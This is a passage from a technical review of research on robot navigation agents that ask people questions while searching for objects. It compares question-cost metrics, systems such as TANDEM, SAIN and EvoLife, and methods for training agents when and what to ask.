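| Route | 0.240 | A hint about the way or the layout, without coordinates or exact moves |
| Confirmation | 0.103 | Whether the object in view is the target, with "yes" only within 3 m |

Zhao and colleagues set the same prices for every navigator, without looking at any test results. But the prices depend on what a language model rated as important in a text. Nobody measured whether navigators with a certain cue found their targets sooner. Two of the five collections consist of route instructions, in which turns and directions are bound to look important. Zhao and colleagues also say they deliberately set the route price highest because route answers give away the most.

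Averaging also hides large differences within a type. The model gave a "high" rating to 90.4% of mentions that identified the target, but only 12.9% of those that gave a colour. Both kinds of cue count as appearance, so a question that reveals only the chair's colour carries the same penalty as one that identifies the chair.

### Weighted Success Rate

Zhao and colleagues use the prices in a measure called Weighted Success Rate. The score of an episode is

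*S* · exp(−Σ *w*ᵢ)

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *w*ᵢ is the price of the *i*th question. The overall result is the average over all episodes. A navigator that asks one region, one route and one confirmation question pays 0.505, which leaves exp(−0.505), or about 0.60 of a success. Eight route questions cost 1.92 and leave about 0.15. If the navigator asks nothing, a success counts in full.

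This penalty multiplies the score, whereas the value calculation subtracts a fixed amount for each question. A route question multiplies the score by 0.787, so it is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by a factor of at least 1.27. If the robot has a 10% chance of finding the chair, the question needs to raise that to 12.7%. At 40%, it needs to raise it to 51%. At 80%, no answer is good enough, because the chance would have to exceed 100%. A navigator that maximises this score should therefore ask for directions when its chance of success is low rather than high, even if the answer would add the same number of percentage points in both cases.

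### How TANDEM chooses its questions

Zhao and colleagues' own navigator, TANDEM, uses a general vision-language model as its planner. At each step the planner receives eight camera views, notes on where it has been, a list of the facts the oracle has confirmed, and the number of questions left. If it decides to move, it picks a view and describes a place to walk to, such as the centre of a doorway. A separate component then finds that place in the view.

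The planner doesn't calculate information gain. It follows written advice about when each question is useful:

- ask about appearance or region within the first two steps, and about both within five, unless the facts are already known;
- ask about the route at a junction where several directions look equally good, or after going round in a loop;
- ask for confirmation as soon as an object in view might be the target;
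- never ask for something the oracle has already answered.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the planner also receives the relative penalties for asking each question, but the prompt they print doesn't include them. The prompt even recommends the question with the highest penalty when it is unclear whether to move or ask at a junction. The navigator therefore seems to limit its questions mostly because of the advice and the list of known facts.

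After the reply to a route question, the program that controls the robot also reports at every step whether the robot is getting closer to the place in the hint and whether it is close enough to stop. The navigator incurs a single penalty of 0.240 for all of these reports. A person who gave the same directions and then went back to work wouldn't provide them.

### What the navigators asked

The test used 500 episodes in simulated homes, with instructions such as "Find a laptop", from a collection with about ten distractors per episode. Zhao and colleagues also tested four other navigators that need no special training, including AIUTA, once with unlimited questions and once under TANDEM's rules. The table gives the results at a radius of 1.5 m, with every navigator using the same small model, Qwen3.5-8B.

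| | Questions, unlimited | SR, unlimited | Weighted, unlimited | Questions, with rules | SR, with rules | Weighted, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 8.25 | 26.7% | 6.4 | 3.44 | 26.0% | 15.9 |
| MapGPT | 8.87 | 15.9% | 3.6 | 3.28 | 16.5% | 10.2 |
| NavGPT | 9.02 | 14.8% | 3.1 | 3.21 | 14.3% | 8.9 |
| AIUTA | 9.06 | 18.6% | 3.7 | 2.61 | 13.0% | 9.2 |
| TANDEM | – | – | – | 3.57 | 35.3% | 21.4 |

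GTA's success rate fell by less than one percentage point when it asked fewer than half as many questions. Many of the extra questions must have been useless. It asked about the target's appearance 1.73 times per episode with no limit and 0.24 times under the rules, although the oracle had only one description to give.

AIUTA was the exception, and its success rate fell by 5.6 points. It was also the only navigator that stopped asking for directions altogether, down from 3.58 route questions per episode when it could ask freely. The other three went from about three route questions per episode to slightly more than one, and their success rates barely fell. This suggests that the first route question in an episode helps far more than the second or third, although the rules also changed the other questions.

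TANDEM asked its appearance and region questions mainly in the first 30–40% of an episode. Confirmation questions had a small peak around 30% of the way through, when TANDEM was checking objects in the wrong rooms, and a much larger one around 80%. It asked route questions throughout the episode, mostly in long corridors, at junctions and at dead ends, and only 7% of them inside a closed room. About 65% of route questions were about where the target's room was, 25% about how rooms were connected, and only 10% about which way to go. Much of this timing matches the written advice, so it shows that the planner could follow the advice, not that it discovered a strategy.

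TANDEM asked an average of 5.33 questions in harder episodes, which had more distractors and longer paths, and 2.32 in easy ones. Most of the increase came from confirmation questions, which rose from 0.05 to 2.60 per episode, apparently because TANDEM was checking similar objects one after another. Two confirmations had a total cost of 0.206, compared with 0.182 for an appearance question that might have ruled out several objects at once, but TANDEM asked about appearance in only about one episode in five.

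Zhao and colleagues also found that the navigator explored less ground after a route answer than before it, by 21.9% in easy episodes and 47.5% in hard ones. The answers may not explain the whole reduction, since a navigator may explore less as it nears its goal anyway.

### Whether the questions paid for themselves

Asking questions raised TANDEM's success rate from 20.0% to 35.3%, with the largest gain in medium-difficulty episodes (18.8 points) and the smallest in hard ones (13.2). Some of the gain may come from not giving up too soon, since the navigator travelled 23.9 m on average with questions and 17.3 m without.

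The weighted scores are harder to interpret because the published figures don't match the definition. A run without questions incurs no penalty, so its weighted score should equal its success rate, which was 20.0% at 1.5 m and 49.2% at 3 m. Zhao and colleagues report 14.2 and 34.2 instead. In the appendix, they repeat that the score equals the success rate when the navigator asks nothing, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

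By the definition, TANDEM's score of 21.4 at 1.5 m is only 1.4 points higher than without asking, and its 40.8 at 3 m is 8.4 points lower. Penalties for asking questions reduced its score by about 40% at both distances. Asking had raised the success rate by about three quarters at 1.5 m, just enough to offset the penalties, but by only about a third at 3 m.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to TANDEM, because the run without questions began with a full description of the target without having to ask for it. Zhao and colleagues may have penalized that run for the description. The penalty for one appearance question and one region question would lower 20.0 to exactly 14.2, but would lower 49.2 to 34.9, not 34.2. If the description counts as one appearance question, the run without questions would score 16.7 and 41.0. TANDEM would then be ahead by 4.7 points at the stricter distance and about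 level at the looser one. Its questions clearly helped it find the target, but whether they helped enough to outweigh the penalty for asking depends on the distance used and on whether the other run is penalized for its description.

Weighted Success Rate also penalizes questions by how much their answers reveal, not by how much trouble they cause. That suits Zhao and colleagues' aim of judging how well a navigator manages on its own, but it is less suitable for judging how much the navigator bothers its owner. The region question carries a larger penalty than the request to confirm a chair, even though an owner can say "the study" in a second but has to stop and look at a photograph to confirm the chair. For the owner, a highly informative answer is a good use of an interruption, but the metric penalizes it more.

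Hemachandra and Walter instead based the penalty for asking a question on the burden on the guide. The penalty depended on how recently the robot had asked any question and how recently it had asked about the same place. They chose the weights by hand, so their penalties are no more objective than Zhao and colleagues', but they do differ between three questions in a minute and three in an hour.

### Questions that a person can answer

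A question with a high expected gain is useless if the helper can't answer it. The formula can account for this only if the robot predicts the helper's replies well, so several researchers have added simple rules for how questions are worded.

One approach is to ask about a single attribute, chosen by comparing the candidates. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a navigator that usually collects at least five candidates before it asks anything. It then looks for a detail that only some of them have, asks whether the target has it, and drops the candidates that don't fit the answer. When searching for one dresser, it asked whether there was a red box nearby and then whether there was a TV on top. The first answer eliminated three candidates, and the second left only the target.

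Kwon and colleagues tested whether the yes-or-no format or the choice of which detail to ask about made the difference. All three navigators in the table asked yes-or-no questions, up to four, on the 831 CoIN episodes with familiar categories.

| What the navigator knew when it wrote a question | Success rate | Questions | Episodes that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the category and earlier answers | 14.1% | 3.0 | 56% |
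| A description of one candidate | 19.6% | 2.7 | 31% |
| A comparison of all the candidates | 23.7% | 2.2 | 2% |

The choice of which detail to ask about mattered. Five equally likely candidates need 2.4 yes-or-no questions on average even with the best splits, so 2.2 is close to the minimum, given that some episodes had fewer candidates. In a separate comparison, switching from open to yes-or-no questions without comparing the candidates made replies much shorter but left success almost unchanged (17.5% and 17.2%).

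In a trial with 20 volunteers, all 20 preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones. Their median time to answer was 2.69 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 9.25 seconds for open ones. The volunteers could see a picture of the target, however. An owner answering from memory might take longer and be unable to recall some details.

The choice of attribute should therefore take into account what people remember. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), 1,200 people looked at a picture of an everyday object, closed it, and ranked the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Printed text and colour usually ranked near the top, while material and size ranked low in every category. The survey didn't include furniture, but it suggests that the robot should ask whether the cushion is green before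 it asks whether the frame is oak.

Terashima and colleagues' system works with objects in a single picture, so it has the complete list of objects that a navigator lacks. It asks about whichever of six attributes has the highest information gain, and breaks ties using the survey's ranking of memorable features. It also lists the options, as in "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" After one question, it identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a model that worded its question freely and 73.7% for one that picked a single attribute by its own judgement. Limiting the question to one attribute therefore isn't enough unless the attribute is well chosen. Terashima and colleagues didn't test a version without the survey, so they don't show how much its ranking contributed. They also chose scenes in which one good question was sufficient, and left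 out any object that the model had failed to detect.

The robot should also use words that the helper understands in the same way. Kwon and colleagues examined 134 episodes in which their navigator had wrongly eliminated the target. In 26% of them, the simulated user and a second model disagreed about the answer, which can happen over whether a shade counts as light brown. Listing the colours of the actual chairs avoids some of this disagreement, because the owner only has to pick the closest match. The right words for places depend on where the helper is. Hemachandra and Walter's robot could ask "Is the kitchen in front of me?" because the guide was standing beside the robot. An owner in another building would need a question about fixed landmarks, such as whether the chair is in the room next to the kitchen.

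Finally, the robot shouldn't ask a question that earlier answers have already settled, even indirectly. If the owner has said that the chair is in the study, the robot learns nothing by asking whether it is at the dining table. TANDEM's list of facts prevents it from repeating a question, and Choudhury and colleagues' filter also removes targets that an earlier answer has ruled out. They found the filter necessary because language models often suggest such targets even when given the whole conversation.

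## Turning an answer into better movement

Suppose the owner tells the robot, "Turn left, go past the bathroom, and it's the second door." The robot can still fail to follow these correct directions. If it uses them only to choose its next move, it turns left and keeps no record of the bathroom or the second door. If it has mapped only the first few metres of the hallway, it can't match "the second door" to anything on its map. If it later asks "Is it this chair?" with two chairs in view, it may apply the "yes" to the wrong chair.

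Zhu and colleagues counted similar losses before they built their own navigator. They ran an adapted version of an existing model on 500 instance-search episodes and examined its 373 failures. In 153 of them, the target appeared only in camera frames that the model skipped between decisions. In another 75, the model detected the target, sometimes with the oracle's confirmation, but still stopped in the wrong place.

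A reply must also suit the way the navigator keeps track of its position. *Talk2Escape* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave existing navigators an oracle that replies with an angle and a distance, such as "turn left about 40°" and 6 m to the goal. With these hints, MapGPT did much worse than NavGPT, although it had been slightly better without help. VLNVerse left this gap unexplained. Li and colleagues suggest that MapGPT, which records its journey in absolute coordinates, has trouble combining them with directions that depend on where it is facing. They didn't test this by giving MapGPT the same hints in coordinate form.

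More hints can also lower a navigator's success rate. On 100 route-following episodes, a third navigator, GTA, succeeded in 48.8% without hints and 66.0% when it got a hint each time it moved away from the goal. When it also got hints for going in circles, the number of hints rose from 279 to 477 and success fell to 54.0%. Li and colleagues think that frequent hints disrupt the navigator's memory of its plan.

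### How SAIN stores a reply

Cao and colleagues designed SAIN to keep every reply in a form that later decisions can use. TANDEM also keeps a list of confirmed facts, but SAIN ties replies to places and objects on a map as well.

| Question | What SAIN stores | Effect on later movement |
|---|---|---|
| "What does the table look like?" | Facts about the target | SAIN compares every candidate with them and picks the most likely room |
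| "Where should I go next?" | A path on the map | Unexplored places near the path get higher scores |
| "Is this the table you want?" | A label on one object, "confirmed" or "rejected" | The robot goes to the object or avoids it |

Directions are the hardest to store, because SAIN has to match words to a map that is still incomplete. It does this in four steps:

1. It reduces the explored floor to a graph of junctions and dead ends, and finds the point on the graph nearest the robot.
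2. It lists paths leading away from that point and keeps the best few from each branch, so that every direction remains available.
3. It describes each path in words, including the first turn, the length and the rooms along the way.
4. A language model discards the paths that start in the wrong direction and chooses the one that best fits the reply.

The chosen path then affects where the robot explores. SAIN gives a score to each frontier, a place where explored space meets unexplored space:

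score = *value* · *route* · *history* · *room*

The *value* is how well the camera's view in that direction matches the target. The *route* factor is up to 4 near the chosen path, and the *room* factor is 1.25 inside the most likely room. The *history* factor is up to 1.5 in the direction the path was heading. A frontier with a value of 0.2 can therefore score 0.2 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.5, higher than one with a value of 0.6 that doesn't fit the owner's directions.

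The route factor ends when the robot reaches the end of the path or gets new directions. The history factor lasts for the whole episode, so "go down the hall" can still influence the search after the robot has left the hall. This factor fades with each new set of directions.

One run on a physical wheeled robot shows the whole process. The person wanted a particular wooden table with chairs around it and a red rose on top. The robot turned in a full circle and asked for a description, which SAIN stored as facts. While exploring, it asked where to go next, matched the reply to a path on its map and followed that path. When its detector reported a table, a vision-language model checked that the outlined object was a table, and SAIN compared its appearance with the stored facts. The match was good enough to keep the table as a candidate but not to accept it. After 344 seconds, the robot asked,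 "Is this the table you want?" The person said yes, SAIN changed the label to "confirmed", and the robot stopped exploring and drove to the table. Cao and colleagues ran further physical trials but report no success rate for them.

### What the stored replies are worth

On VL-LN Bench, SAIN succeeded in 25.4% of episodes with an SPL of 14.17%, while the best earlier dialogue agent succeeded in 20.2% with an SPL of 13.07%. SAIN needed no training for the task. But it used a newer vision-language model and asked 4.58 questions per episode, compared with 1.76 for the earlier agent, so better storage may not explain the whole difference. The table shows how SAIN's results changed with the number of questions it was allowed.

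| Questions allowed | Questions asked | SR | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.6% | 1.56% |
| One description | 1.00 | 20.6% | 10.43% |
| One description, three confirmations | 1.84 | 17.4% | 10.00% |
| One of each type | 2.14 | 22.0% | 12.95% |
| One description, three routes | 2.67 | 22.6% | 12.77% |
| One description, no limit on the others | 4.58 | 25.4% | 14.17% |

The first question brought 9.0 of the 13.8 points that SAIN gained from dialogue. Adding only confirmation questions lowered success by 3.2 points. Cao and colleagues say that confirmation is useful only once the robot has found plausible candidates, which could explain the lack of a gain but not a loss. The loss is 16 episodes out of 500, so it may be chance, or the robot may have attached replies to the wrong object. The oracle's "yes" means only that the target is in view and nearby, so a robot asking about one dining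 chair would get a "yes" if the right chair stood next to it.

Cao and colleagues also removed parts of SAIN one at a time.

| Part removed | Questions | Steps | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 | 218 | 25.4% |
| Route factor | 4.75 | 230 | 19.0% |
| Check on the detector's reports | 4.28 | 177 | 20.0% |
| History factor | 4.76 | 234 | 20.8% |
| Room factor | 4.52 | 222 | 24.0% |
| Detailed comparison with stored facts | 9.08 | 409 | 24.0% |

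Without the route factor, SAIN asked almost five questions per episode and did slightly worse than the version that asked only for a description. The extra questions didn't help because the directions had too little influence on where it explored. Removing the history factor was almost as harmful, which supports the idea that directions should keep influencing the agent beyond the next few moves. Replacing the detailed comparison with a single direct question to the vision-language model hardly changed the success rate but nearly doubled the number of steps and questions.

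Dialogue also changed how SAIN failed. The number of episodes in which the robot reached the target's surroundings but didn't finish correctly fell from 212 without dialogue to 93 with it. But the number in which it stopped somewhere else, without ever coming within 3 m of the target, rose from 106 to 191. A robot with a description seems more likely to accept the first object that fits, even if another fits equally well.

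### Keeping answers for longer

Zhu and colleagues' navigator stores each exchange with the camera picture it refers to and a box around the object. When it kept the pictures from its last 50 decisions, it succeeded in 43.4% of episodes and asked 3.32 questions on average. When it kept pictures from the last 400, it succeeded in 41.0% and asked 2.74. They think a short memory makes the navigator ask again about objects it has already ruled out, while a long one contains more misleading pictures. The difference in success is only 12 episodes out of 500, so the drop in questions may be the more important result.

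EvoLife, a system by Sheng and colleagues, keeps replies after the task is over. It saves records of places, each with a position, a description, pictures and any dialogue that took place there. The agent can search these records, correct them, or retire them when they are out of date. The table compares three conditions on the same 100 route-following tasks, with two language models.

| | GPT-6 Astra, SR | GPT-6 Astra, SPL | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, SR | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, SPL |
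|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, no questions | 86% | 63.7% | 55% | 39.5% |
| First visit, with questions | 100% | 82.2% | 98% | 70.8% |
| Second visit, with memory but no questions | 100% | 93.3% | 99% | 86.0% |

Asking helped the weaker model more, raising its success rate by 43 points with 3.21 questions per episode. On the second visit, both models did at least as well without asking any questions. But the second visit repeated the same tasks, and the memory held pictures and places as well as dialogue. Sheng and colleagues didn't test a memory from a first visit without questions, so it isn't clear how much the stored replies contributed.

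Much of the gain from asking came from checking whether the robot had arrived, which kept it from stopping too early. In a separate test with GPT-6 Astra, the program ended each episode as soon as the navigator asked for this confirmation. Success on the route-following tasks was then 90%, only four points above the navigator that never asked. SPL was still about ten points higher because directions shortened the journey. On one object-search benchmark, success fell from 100% to 69%.

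In the physical trial, EvoLife first guided a robot about 87 m from room 625 to a lift, and the robot recorded landmarks such as a glass office on the way. When it returned, it had to ask someone to open the door of room 625, so it needed a physical action rather than a spoken answer. The robot took new pictures to check that the way was clear before it went in. The next morning, it compared its view of the room with its records, chose the right saved map and travelled about 60 m to the glass office.

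### Treating a hint as evidence

Some replies don't name a path or an object. If the owner says that the chair is "near the front door", the robot shouldn't treat this as an order to drive to the door. It can use the remark to update its probabilities, as *Spatial Language Understanding for Object Search in Partially Observed City-scale Environments* (2020) proposed for robots searching outdoors. The update follows Bayes' rule:

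*p*(*x* | remark) ∝ *p*(remark | *x*) · *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the target is at place *x*, and *p*(remark | *x*) is the probability that the owner would make the remark if the target were there. The robot can update *p*(*x*) again after each look around. In this example, which uses invented numbers, six chairs are equally likely to be the target, and the robot would recognise the right one 90% of the time if it searched the correct room.

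| Room | At the start | Chance of the remark | After the remark | After searching the dining room in vain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining room (four chairs) | 67% | 0.3 | 63% | 15% |
| Study | 17% | 0.6 | 32% | 73% |
| Bedroom | 17% | 0.1 | 5% | 12% |

The middle column is the difficult one to fill in, because people use such phrases loosely. Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, used the judgements of 56 people to train a network to estimate its values from a map. When a building had several entrances, the network gave high probabilities for "in front of the building" to the area outside each one. On average, it was about as accurate as rules written by experts.

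*Human-AI Co-Navigation for Indoor Object Search Under Uncertainty* (Ghita, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. A small vision-language model ranks the landmarks in a house, such as a bed or a desk, by how likely the target is to be near them, and the robot heads for the top-ranked one. When a hint arrives, such as "It should be next to the bed", the program adds it to the prompt and the model ranks the landmarks again.

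Across 20 scenes and 1,817 episodes, the robot succeeded 78.8% of the time without hints and 87.8% of the time with one correct hint at a random moment. With that hint, SPL rose from 63.7% to 76.4%, and the average path shortened from 15.1 m to 10.6 m. When a program gave up to three hints whenever the robot seemed stuck, the success rate was 87.0%, and a less reliable version of the program led to 86.6%.

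The new rankings may not explain all of these gains. In the episodes where Ghita and colleagues measured whether hints changed the robot's target landmark, the single hint always did, the first program's hints never did, and the less reliable version's hints did 9.6% of the time. Yet all three produced similar success rates. The task was also easier than finding one particular chair, because any object of the right category counted, the robot had a correct list of landmarks from the start, and it stopped automatically once it was close enough.

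### When the answer and the camera disagree

People make mistakes when they give directions. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) sorts these into wrong directions, wrong objects and wrong rooms, and attributes the last two to faulty memory of the place. The agent in *I2EDL* (2024) compares the instruction with what it sees on the way. When it suspects a mistake, it asks the person whether a particular word is wrong and gets a replacement, such as "lamp" for "fireplace". This worked better than questioning the person at random.

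A robot that doubts a reply can accept it, reject it, check for itself or ask again. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, choose among these by expected loss. If a claim is true with probability π, a false acceptance costs *C*₁ and a wrongful rejection costs *C*₂, the expected losses are

accept: (1 − π) · *C*₁

reject: π · *C*₂

Checking and asking each carry their own loss, plus the expected loss from any doubt that remains. In one example, a person says a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. With π at 0.5 and a loss of 1 for wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the claim, accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and checking has a loss of 0.10, so the agent checks. It opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

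Cheng and colleagues tested this method, GAVA, in a text-only household simulation. In one set of 308 cases, GAVA started from estimates of where objects are usually found and made 4 errors. A rule that used the same estimates to accept or reject claims without checking them made 32. GAVA also used fewer actions and questions than an agent that always checked. But it had no clear advantage over a rule that could ask the speaker again but not look for itself, so the test doesn't show which kind of check is better. Every method eventually completed every task, so a wrong belief only wasted time.

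Checking was also unusually reliable in the simulation, because the agent received a complete list of an open cabinet's contents. A camera can miss a chair behind a table, so a robot that sees no chair in a room should lower its estimate of the chance that one is there without ruling it out.

Whether the robot should trust the owner or its own observations depends on what they disagree about. The owner decides which chair is the target, so no picture can show that this choice is wrong. But the owner may misremember the cushion's colour or not know that someone has moved the chair. If the robot sees a white cushion where the owner described a green one, it should look from another angle and then send a photograph. If it has searched the whole study and found no chair, it should say so when it asks again. Repeating the original question would probably get the same mistaken reply. Cheng and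 colleagues leave this problem out of their formula by assuming that the second reply is equally reliable whether or not the first was wrong.

In one of Sheng and colleagues' episodes, a second question helped because the navigator described what it had found. The guide had first told it to look for a white dresser with a mirror above it, in a room where the bed had a pink cover, which was true but fitted two rooms. The navigator reached a small bedroom with a pink bed and a tall white chest under a mirror, described them, and asked whether this was the one. The guide said the dresser was in a different bedroom, and the navigator eventually found it in a larger room that also had a pink bed.

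A navigator that stores replies also has to correct any that are wrong. If the owner gets the cushion's colour wrong, SAIN will check every chair against that colour and may reject the right one without asking. EvoLife's agent can revise a record, but first it has to notice that the record doesn't match what the camera shows.

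## Training an agent to ask

Researchers have used four methods to get navigation agents to ask for help. Some agents follow a fixed rule based on their confidence. Others learn by imitating recorded examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and learns which ones bring reward. The fourth method is to prompt a general model without further training.

| Method | What the builder supplies | How it tends to fail |
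|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule | A working navigator and a threshold | It stays silent when the navigator is confidently wrong |
| Imitation | Thousands of example journeys or decisions with questions | The agent copies how often the examples contain questions, but not the reasons for them |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulator, an automatic helper and a reward for each outcome | The agent never asks, or asks constantly, if the rewards are badly chosen |
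| Prompting | A capable model, written instructions and software for moving | Some models ask far too much and others hardly at all |

### A confidence rule against a learned question

*Just Ask* (Chi, Eric and colleagues, 2019) compared a rule with reinforcement learning on the same route-following task. In one example, the instruction tells the navigator to stop before it reaches the bed, but two bedroom doors are in view. The navigator can ask only what to do next, and an oracle replies with the next move on the shortest path.

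Under the rule, the navigator asks whenever its two most probable moves are too close together:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ < ε

If the left door has a probability of 0.5 and the right door 0.3, the gap is 0.2, so the navigator asks for help when the threshold ε is 0.3 but not when it is 0.1. The rule works with an existing navigator and needs no training.

For the learned version, Chi and colleagues added "ask" to the navigator's moves. The navigator earned 2 points for stopping within 3 m of the goal, lost 2 for failing, and lost between 0.1 and 0.5 for each question. At every step, it also earned points for getting closer to the goal and lost points for straying from the described route. Without the penalty for straying, it asked at every step. Chi and colleagues think a navigator that keeps to the route meets fewer ambiguous situations.

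| | Questions, familiar houses | Success, familiar houses | Questions, new houses | Success, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 55.1% | 0 | 47.1% |
| Rule, ε = 0.1 | 0.58 | 61.4% | 0.56 | 56.2% |
| Rule, ε = 0.3 | 1.34 | 75.9% | 1.33 | 69.5% |
| Rule, ε = 0.5 | 1.95 | 85.4% | 1.99 | 80.7% |
| Learned, penalty 0.1 | 1.25 | 79.0% | 1.92 | 73.2% |
| Learned, penalty 0.3 | 0.74 | 70.4% | 1.41 | 67.6% |
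| Learned, penalty 0.5 | 0.06 | 59.0% | 0.15 | 49.4% |

For a similar number of questions, the learned version did slightly better than the rule in familiar houses, but the rule did better in new ones. The learned version asked more in new houses, where the navigator made more mistakes. The rule asked equally often in both, because the gap between the top two moves was apparently no smaller in new houses. The learned version seems to have timed its questions less well in new houses, since it still did worse than the rule there despite its extra questions.

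The agent received a lot of help in both cases. Journeys had about five moves, so an oracle that answered twice chose about 40% of them.

The penalty is also hard to set. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 cut the average number of questions in new houses from 0.85 to 0.15. A builder can change the rule's threshold at any time, but has to retrain the learned version for each new penalty.

The learned version coped better with a helper who made mistakes. When 40% of the answers were wrong, it asked 4.44 questions instead of 1.92 and still succeeded in 72.2% of episodes. The rule-based version still asked about two questions, and its success rate fell from 80.7% to 56.2%. A higher threshold would have let it ask more too, but Chi and colleagues didn't test one with the unreliable helper.

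*ELBA* (Shen, Bis and colleagues, 2023) uses a confidence rule to decide when to ask and a trained network to decide what to ask. Its agent does household tasks such as boiling a potato. When the agent's entropy is high, it generates several questions with answers, and the network picks a pair that suits the situation. The agent then "asks" the question only if the answer would lower its entropy. A robot couldn't do this with a person, because it would have to know the answer before deciding to ask. Many of the answers come from the agent's own planner.

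In new rooms, ELBA completed 5.7% of tasks, compared with 4.9% for the same agent without questions. In familiar rooms, a version that asked every three steps did better than one that asked when confused, but it asked 102 questions per task instead of 44. Even 44 is far too many for a simple chore like boiling a potato.

### Imitating a script

Imitation needs recordings of journeys that include questions, and people produce these slowly. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generated the 41,891 journeys in VL-LN Bench, with 95,559 questions and answers. The program explores a house by moving from one frontier to another. Nine times out of ten it picks the frontier nearest to the last one it chose, and otherwise the one nearest to the target. It asks questions according to three rules:

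- at the start, it asks about one attribute of the target, chosen at random from colour, texture, material, shape and placement;
- when it picks the frontier that leads towards the target, it asks for directions;
- when an object of the target's category is in the centre of the picture and within 3 m, it asks whether this is the one.

The rule for directions is a poor example to learn from. Suppose the program reaches the same junction in two recordings, with the same pictures and the same conversation so far. In one recording it happens to pick the frontier that leads to the study, so it asks for directions and turns left. In the other it picks the nearest frontier, asks nothing and turns right into the kitchen. The difference depends on the target's hidden location and a random draw, and a model that learns from the recordings sees neither. It can only learn how often the program asks in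 such places, not to ask when it is lost. VNLA's navigator had the same trouble with its teacher's two rules that depended on the goal's location.

A navigator can learn the other two rules because they depend on things it can observe, but they have little to do with uncertainty either. The program asks about a red chair even after the owner has said that the target is green. It has no uncertainty to demonstrate, because it recognises the target with a perfect detector and asks questions only to create dialogue.

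The script is better at teaching a model how to use answers. In the recordings, the program asks for directions when it is about to head towards the target, so the movement that follows usually matches the reply. A model can learn from this what "turn right at the brown table" means in practice.

To measure the effect of the dialogue, Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. Both learned from the same 11,661 instance-search journeys that remained after filtering, along with other navigation data. Only one version had the dialogue. The table gives their success rates on 500 test episodes.

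| | Given only the category | Given a full description |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without dialogue | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Trained with dialogue, but gets no answers | 15.4% | 21.8% |
| Trained with dialogue, and gets answers | 20.2% | 25.0% |

The middle row suggests that the gain came from the answers, not the extra text in training. Given only the category, the model asked fewer than two questions per episode, although it could ask up to five. Huang and colleagues think this reflects the number of questions in the training journeys.

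The order of the questions also mattered. When the model could ask only one question, its success rate was 15.8%, hardly better than with none, because it usually asked about a single attribute. SAIN, which asked for a whole description, gained nine points from its first question on the same benchmark, though the comparison is rough because the navigators differ in other ways. Still, a robot trained on a script with questions only about single attributes, such as the chair's material, can't learn from it to ask for everything the owner remembers.

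Better questions alone wouldn't have fixed most of this model's failures. With a full description and dialogue, it failed in 375 episodes. In 150 it came near the target without recognising it, and in 124 it stopped at another object of the same category. Huang and colleagues attribute these two kinds of recognition failure, which make up 73% of the total, to trouble matching written attributes to images. Dialogue cut the number of episodes in which the model never got near the target from 84 to 46, but recognition failures hardly changed (270 without dialogue and 274 with it).

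Some of the 274 may have a simpler cause, which is that the model skipped the only frames showing the target. Zhu and colleagues often found this when they examined the failures of a similar model. For failures that do come from matching, Huang and colleagues suggest training on pairs of objects in the same category with different attributes, such as a green chair and a white one.

### Imitating a larger model's doubt

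Zorzi and colleagues took their training examples from a larger model instead of a script. Their navigator, Light-CoNav, adds a small vision-language model to VLFM, the explorer that AIUTA also uses. Whenever VLFM detects an object of the right category, the small model compares the picture with the owner's description. It writes its reasoning and a score: 0 for "certainly not the target", 1 for "unsure" and 2 for "certainly the target". If the score is 1, it also writes a question.

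Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 24,000 examples of such judgements, but few of them contained questions. Zorzi and colleagues added about 4,000 more by having the smaller Gemini 3 Flash play a game in which it saw one candidate after another and could ask about the target. They used about 16,000 of the 28,000 examples for training, which has two stages:

1. The model learns to write the reasoning and the score, without any questions or earlier answers. This stage teaches it to compare a picture with a description. A version that learned to give only the score made larger errors.
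2. The model learns to write questions and to take earlier answers into account. It sees ten examples with a question for every one without. Zorzi and colleagues included the latter so that the new training wouldn't disrupt what the model had learned in the first stage.

A student can learn these examples more easily than the script's requests for directions, because each score depends on a picture and a description that the student also receives. But the scores reflect Gemini's uncertainty, so training on them could make a weaker student overconfident. If Gemini can tell that a chair is oak and the student can't, the example will be labelled "certain", and the student will learn to sound certain about a detail it can't see.

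Training cut the model's questions from 2.74 to 0.20 per picture, and the trained model made far more correct decisions. However, when the description was only a category, it tended to decide at once, although a question is most useful then. Zorzi and colleagues suggest that models of up to 30 billion parameters tend to act on vague descriptions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same model asked so often before training. Training examples that test for a match may also teach the model to answer "certain", because any picture of a bed matches the description "bed".

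### Paying for useful questions

With reinforcement learning, an agent can learn from the consequences of its own questions. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a small vision-language model for a task called Ask-to-Act. A person asks for an object, such as a cup, and names the table where the robot should put it. The house has several cups, so the robot has to find them, work out which one the person means, and deliver it. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size.

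The reward at each step is

*r* = 10 · *success* + 2.5 · *subgoal* + (1/*K*) · *useful question* − 0.05 · *over budget* − 0.01

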